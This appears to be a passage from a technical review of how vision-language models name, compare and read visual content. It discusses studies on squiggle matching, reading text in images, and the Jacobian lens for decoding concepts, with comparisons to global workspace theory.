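Names can also help people to see differences. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, and Russian speakers distinguish two blues faster when the colours fall on opposite sides of that boundary. The advantage disappears when they do a verbal task at the same time, but not when they do a spatial one, which suggests that people use the words while they compare the colours. Xie and Alanwar warn that several replications have failed to support a related claim that such effects are stronger in the right half of the visual field.

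### Teaching names, and training without them

If VLMs fail on squiggles because they have no names for them, teaching them invented names should help. Shahgir and colleagues trained two small models to name ten squiggles and answer simple questions about them, but not to match squiggles across two pictures. They then gave the models the matching task again.

| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
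|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings, such as "0QK2Z2" | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| People's names, such as "John" | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary objects, such as "brick" | 86.0% | 50.5% |

All three kinds of name helped both models. After learning the names, Qwen labeled the marked squiggle a stack of bricks in its written reasoning, then chose the candidate it had given the same label. But a model that learns to name ten squiggles also learns to tell them apart, so the names may not explain all of the improvement. A useful control would be to train a model on the same squiggles with questions that require no names, such as which of two is wider.

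The models did not need names to match shapes. The researchers trained fresh copies of the two models directly on the matching task with 1,000 pairs of pictures, then tested them on squiggles they had never seen. Both reached 98.7% accuracy. They also matched drawings of small mazes almost perfectly, although they had not been trained on mazes. On the most complex mazes, accuracy fell to 62.8% for Qwen and 81.1% for Gemma, still far above guessing.

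This training can't have taught a model names for mazes, so the model probably learned to compare shapes directly. Logit lens evidence supports this. The directly trained Qwen model produced words that separated the squiggles less well than those of the model taught ordinary names, yet it was more accurate. Direct training also raised its accuracy on photographs of unknown faces from 41.1% to 60.4%.

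A VLM often has the visual information it needs to inspect things that have no names, such as scratches on a lens, and a small amount of training can teach it to use that information. This suggests that standard training rarely requires a model to make direct comparisons, because most questions about photographs can be answered with names.

### Reading words and using them

The gap can appear even when an image contains only words. In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) gave VLMs pictures of short texts that contained the answer to a question. With characters 15 pixels high, Qwen3-VL-8B's transcripts included the answer for 84% of the questions. On those questions, the model answered 66.4% correctly when given its own transcript as text, but only 55.7% when given the picture. Most of its wrong answers from pictures were other names or things mentioned in the same text, so it had not simply misread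 the letters.

The gap shrank as the characters got larger, to 3.8 points at 24 pixels. It stayed between about 11 and 14 points from the 2-billion to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, even though the share of answers that the model could copy out rose from 62% to 88%.

Models that reason in writing before they answer had little or no gap, apparently because they quote the text as they reason. Shi tested this by editing the reasoning of two such models. Most of the benefit remained when the edited version still contained the answer, but it disappeared when Shi removed every mention of the answer. Among the newest models, GPT-6.1 had a gap of 3.6 points and Gemini 4 had none.

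The timing inside Qwen3-VL-8B suggests a reason for the gap. Shi blocked attention to the picture layer by layer and found that the answer draws on it mostly between layers 14 and 30 of 36. The logit lens could not decode the written words from the image tokens until layer 24, and they became much clearer only around layer 30. The answer took about 81% of what it used from the picture before the words were readable this way. The words may have been present earlier in a form that the logit lens misses.

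Describing an image in words helps only if words can capture the relevant details. Answering from a transcript lowered accuracy by 8.3 points when the evidence was purely pictorial.

### What newer models can do without reasoning

VLMs are not necessarily bad at basic visual tasks in general. *From Perception to Integration* tested four 2026 models with their written reasoning switched off. In the feature-binding task, the models had to name the colour of an outlined shape among several coloured shapes. In the numerosity task, they had to decide which side of a picture had more dots. In other tasks, they had to judge where one object was relative to another, or what a partly hidden shape looked like in full. A composite task combined these skills by having the models decide which side had more red circles when other objects partly covered the shapes.

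| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 12B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature binding | 98.0% | 99.8% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 25% |
| Spatial relations | 99.8% | 100% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 25% |
| Numerosity | 79.6% | 85.2% | 72.4% | 86.5% | 50% |
| Partly hidden shapes | 76.8% | 80.5% | 81.4% | 72.9% | 25% |
| Composite | 58.5% | 66.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% | 50% |

The models were nearly perfect at naming a colour and almost as good at naming a position. Numerosity was harder, even though its answers, "left" and "right", are also common words. So having a common word for the answer isn't enough when the model has to compare two quantities to find it. None of these tasks required a graded answer or involved shapes without names, so the high scores don't conflict with the results on slant and squiggles.

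The composite task used pairs of pictures that differed just enough to change which side was correct. Without reasoning, the models got both pictures right in only 21.0% of pairs. Their average accuracy was 58.6%, so they must have chosen the same side for both pictures in about three quarters of pairs. With written reasoning, they got both right in 61.8% of pairs. Gemma 4 12B improved least, from 15% to 34%, and in 42% of its attempts it reached the length limit before giving an answer.

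## How a question changes which visual concepts can be read inside the model

A VLM can answer both "What is it?" and "What colour is it?" about the same photograph of a blue cup. In a model such as LLaVA, the image tokens can't receive information from the question after them, so their hidden states are the same for both questions. The model must therefore select "cup" or "blue" at the tokens after the image. Researchers can use the Jacobian lens, a method from July 2026, to list the words that those later states make more likely and see how the list changes with the question.

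### Reading words from slopes

The logit lens treats an early hidden state as if it were already in the format the output layer uses, so it often returns nonsense in early layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this difference in format, and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final state changes when one number in an earlier state changes very slightly.

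The slopes vary between inputs because they depend on what the model is doing with the state. Gurnee and colleagues averaged them over a thousand text prompts, and included effects on later tokens as well as the current one. This gives one fixed matrix *J* per layer, which takes the place of all the layers that follow:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*<sub>U</sub> Norm[*J h*])

Here *h* is the hidden state, Norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output layer, and *W*<sub>U</sub> is the output matrix. The result ranks every word in the vocabulary by how strongly the state tends to push the model towards outputting it, now or later.

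Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. Raising the second number of an early state by 0.01 raises the first number of the final state by 0.03 on one input and by 0.04 on another, so the average slope is 3.5. Suppose also that the first number of the early state affects the second number of the final state with a slope of 1, and that the other two slopes are 0. The lens then turns *h* = (1, 2) into *J h* = (3.5 × 2, 1 × 1) = (7, 1). A common form of Norm divides this by its root mean square, √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, which gives (1.4, 0.2). If the output matrix has the rows (1, 0) for "blue" and (0, 1) for "cup", the logits are 1.4 for "blue" and 0.2 for "cup", and softmax gives "blue" a probability of about 77%. The logit lens would have ranked "cup" first, because it applies the output matrix to (1, 2) without first multiplying by *J*.

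### Fitting the lens to images

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the method to VLMs, with one lens for the vision encoder and one for the language decoder. For the encoder, they computed the slopes from a patch through the connector and the whole decoder to the final state. This lens can return words for a patch even though the encoder has no vocabulary. If it returns "yellow", the patch's state tends to make the decoder more likely to output "yellow", but this doesn't show that the encoder has assigned the patch to a colour category.

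An image usually takes many more tokens than a question. If an input has 900 image tokens, 90 text tokens and 10 formatting tokens, a plain average of the decoder's slopes would give the image 90% of the weight. Huang and Wang averaged within each of these three groups and then across them, so that each group counts for a third. They included only effects on the final states of text tokens, because the model produces no output at image positions.

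Huang and Wang also subtracted the average hidden state of many ordinary photographs before applying the lens. Without this step, the lens returns words such as "photo" and "image" for almost any picture, because all pictures have a lot in common. Suppose, ignoring Norm, that a picture of a cup gets a logit of 9 for "photo" and 3 for "cup", while the average photograph gets 9 and 1. Subtracting leaves 0 for "photo" and 2 for "cup", so "cup" now ranks first.

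Huang and Wang averaged the states of all image tokens in layer 32 of Qwen3-VL-8B's decoder and checked whether each photograph's main object appeared among the top ten words. It did for 0.8% of 128 photographs before they subtracted the average photograph and for 69.5% after. When they instead took each word's highest score at any single token, the same subtraction lowered the share from 6.3% to 1.6%. The method's success therefore depends heavily on how researchers combine the tokens.

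### Objects, colours and materials

Huang and Wang also applied the encoder lens to single patches and mapped the results. For a kitchen scene, they chose a list of object names and a list of colours, then labelled each patch with the highest-scoring word from each list. At layer 25 of the encoder, "banana", "apple" and "cup" appeared in the right places. On the colour map, "yellow" and "red" coincided with the fruit and "blue" with a bowl. In a desk scene, "glass" marked a bottle and "ceramic" a cup, though the material labels were more scattered than the object and colour labels. The highest-scoring word for a plant pot was "cup" at layer 18 and "plant" at layer 25.

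The maps make the readings look more definite than they are. Each patch shows the highest-ranked word from a short list chosen for that scene, and is blank only if that word ranks below 10,000th in the whole vocabulary. A patch can therefore be labelled "yellow" even when thousands of other words score higher. Maps of two scenes at two layers are also too few to show whether colours generally become readable before objects, as the order of features in InceptionV1 might suggest.

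The 128 photographs show more clearly how object names develop with depth. The names became easier to read towards the end of the encoder and stayed so through the connector. They became harder to read at the start of the decoder, then easier again in its later layers. As with the typical colours of objects, which the probes temporarily failed to read, the information may have changed form rather than been lost.

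### What the question changes

To measure the effect of the question, Huang and Wang used 100 photographs, each with three chosen objects. For each object, they wrote a question that identified it by its colour, position or relation to other things, without naming it. They read the decoder's state at the last token before the answer. A photograph counted as a success at a given layer only if the requested object ranked above the other two for all three questions. If the state did not depend on the question, the same object would rank first every time and the success rate would be zero.

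The success rate was close to zero in the early layers of Qwen3-VL-8B and rose sharply in later layers. It rose much less when the researchers replaced the photographs with a plain grey image, so most of the selection depended on the picture rather than on hints in the questions. They found the same pattern in nine VLMs from three families, and larger models generally selected more reliably.

All of these questions ask for an object, so we can't use them to compare the effects of "What is it?" and "What colour is it?". The closest evidence comes from a single picture with a blue cup on the left and a yellow book on the right. Asking about the left object made "cup" more readable than "book", and asking about the right object did the reverse. In many of the same layers, "blue" was also more readable with the left question and "yellow" with the right one, although neither question mentioned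 colour. If this holds for other pictures, asking about an object may also make some of its visible properties more readable, even when the user only wants to know what the object is.

Gurnee and colleagues compared different kinds of question more directly, but with text instead of images. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose lines were about the same length. When the model had to continue the passage, it broke lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens readings. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readings at twenty positions. Exchanging numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties inside the model changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

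The model must have had some measure of line length in both cases, but it was readable through the lens as a number only when the question required one. Colour might work the same way in a VLM. A cup's blue colour could help the model tell it from another cup without "blue" becoming readable through the lens.

A word can also be readable without affecting the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But with the same replacement, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

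The wording of a question may also affect whether a VLM uses information its encoder has detected. In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a picture of a cup in a gloved hand. LLaVA-Next-8B answered that the cup was on a surface, although it attended to the hand and the encoder's SAE items for knitted gloves were active. It answered correctly when the question offered "a hand with a mitten" instead of "a hand". Lim and colleagues suggest that the model had not connected the gloves with the word "hand". The model might also have chosen the more detailed option regardless of the picture. Asking the new question about a cup on a table could test this.

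### Changing the concept to change the answer

Both groups also tested whether the words they read from the hidden states affect later reasoning. Each word has a direction in the space of hidden states along which its lens score rises fastest. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens returns "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the hidden states' components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts with an unspoken step like this one, these swaps produced the answer matching the swapped-in word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

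The same change can affect answers to different questions. For example, exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But the method is unreliable. It produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 combinations of questions and replacements, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change.

Huang and Wang ran a similar experiment with pictures of flags. Swapping the single directions for "Canada" and "Australia" changed which country Qwen3-VL-8B named for the Canadian flag, but the model still gave the capital as Ottawa. They then described each country with 25 directions, chosen to reconstruct how the hidden state for its flag differed from those for other flags. Canada's directions included "maple", which ranked only 116th in the lens. Replacing the parts of the state along all the chosen directions changed the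 capital to Canberra. Across the set of flags, even five directions per country redirected nearly every answer about the capital, while a longer list of different ways to write the country's name redirected fewer than half.

These results are good evidence that a category recognised in a picture can feed into further inferences, as Block requires of a concept. But the researchers took the replacement values from a run in which the model was naming the capital for the Australian flag, and inserted them at every decoder layer. In the late layers of that run, the state already contains "Canberra". Huang and Wang left out words for the capital when they chose the directions, but directions overlap, so they may still have transferred part of the answer along with the country. Gurnee and colleagues addressed a similar problem by showing that replacing the unspoken step takes effect at earlier layers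 than replacing the answer.

The country directions also capture only one of the ways the model reaches the capital. Huang and Wang replaced the flag with a grey image and restored only the parts of the state along 35 directions for the country. The model then gave the right capital in about 85% of cases. But removing these parts from the normal run made the answer wrong in only 15% of cases. Similarly, Qwen3-VL-4B still named objects correctly when researchers blocked its usual route from image to answer.

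All the interventions on pictures concerned countries. Replacing "blue" with "red" for the cup would test whether a colour readable with the lens also affects the model's answer.

### When selection develops in training

To see when selection develops, Huang and Wang joined a CLIP encoder to the language model Gemma-2-9B-it. They kept both models' weights fixed and trained the connector between them on captions for 12,000 steps. At several points, they tested the model with a picture of a cup on the left and a book on the right. Both names became more readable early on, but "book" stayed ahead whichever object the question asked about. After 1,000 steps, the two questions began to have clearly different effects, and later in training each one favoured the object it asked about.

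This result comes from one picture in one training run, so the order may not be general. Repeating the test with the 100 three-object photographs would help test this. The result also doesn't show that the decoder learned to select, because its weights never changed. Perhaps the decoder could already select among things described in text, and the connector gradually learned to produce image tokens that the decoder could treat the same way.

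### Concepts shared by text and images in Claude

In the same training run, Huang and Wang compared the hidden states for pictures of 32 kinds of object with those for text naming the objects. Comparing the states only along an object's lens directions distinguished its pictures from other pictures increasingly well as training went on. The cosine between the complete states remained almost useless for this. Pictures and text may therefore share particular directions while most of their hidden states differ.

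Claude's best-known shared feature is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic's researchers reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. They had trained the SAE only on text, so its training could not have taught it to group the photographs with the words. When they raised the feature's activity far above its normal range, Claude claimed to be the bridge. This goes further than the evidence for CLIP's multimodal neurons because it shows that the feature affects what a language model writes. It doesn't show that Claude uses the feature in the same way when it answers a question about a photograph.

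Gurnee and colleagues also used the Jacobian lens to show, in one example, that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised an image of a face. Their experiments with line lengths, languages and countries all used text. Repeating them with images would show whether a question changes what can be read inside Claude in the same way it does in Qwen3-VL.

### The comparison with a global workspace

Both groups interpret their results with global workspace theory, an account of how information becomes conscious in the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes work in parallel and compete to place information in a shared workspace, which holds little at a time but makes its contents available to all of them. In a well-known experiment, many people who were counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit. The theory would explain this as information about the gorilla losing the competition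 to enter the workspace.

Gurnee and colleagues found similar properties in Claude, where about 25 word directions are typically active at once and account for less than 10% of the variance in the hidden states. The lens gives meaningful readings from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output. In those layers, MLPs amplify word directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Removing the strongest word directions left Claude able to answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on prompts with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero.

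The researchers also mixed the input vectors of two country names in different proportions. In the early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country as the mixture changed, then switched abruptly to the other. So a single model can use graded representations in its early layers and nearly discrete ones later, at least for words.

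The comparison with the brain is incomplete. According to the theory, the brain's workspace sends information back to the specialised processes through loops, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. Gurnee and colleagues also note that a language model has no clearly separate input processes that could compete. Huang and Wang have not identified how a VLM would broadcast visual information. They set the workspace's boundaries by hand, partly from the same readings that they report as improving inside it, and they acknowledge that those readings can't confirm the boundaries.

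Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the scientists behind the theory's neuronal version, recount several rounds of exchanges with the Anthropic team in May and June 2026 in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. The team changed its report partly in response to their queries. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits their model with inspiring much of the work.

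Huang and Wang say they use "conscious" only for functional properties and don't claim that VLMs have subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on how those properties relate to experience.

### What the lens can miss

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens can return only entries in the model's vocabulary, and no single entry stands for a slant of 37° or for a particular squiggle. The readings are also an unstructured list. If "blue", "yellow", "cup" and "book" all rank highly, the list doesn't show which object is blue.

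The lens is also a linear approximation, because slopes describe only the effects of small changes. Averaging the slopes can hide a state that pushes the output one way in some contexts and the opposite way in others. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the first third of the model lacks readable concepts or the lens fails to find them. Huang and Wang describe a variant by Blank and colleagues that measures influence differently and finds some concepts in earlier layers, so the original lens probably misses at least some concepts there.

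Huang and Wang's study is a recent preprint, and some of its most interesting results come from single pictures. They also describe an experiment by Kawada and Kellis that raises doubts about how much of a model's reasoning depends on what the lens can read. Kawada and Kellis divided the hidden states of two language models into a part that the Jacobian lens can reconstruct and a remainder. They swapped each part between runs in which the model accepted an answer supplied to it and runs in which it did not. Swapping the readable part did not change the rate of acceptance, but swapping the remainder lowered it. Gurnee and colleagues had already found that routine tasks such as continuing a passage don't depend on the readable part, but deciding whether to accept someone else's answer doesn't seem routine.
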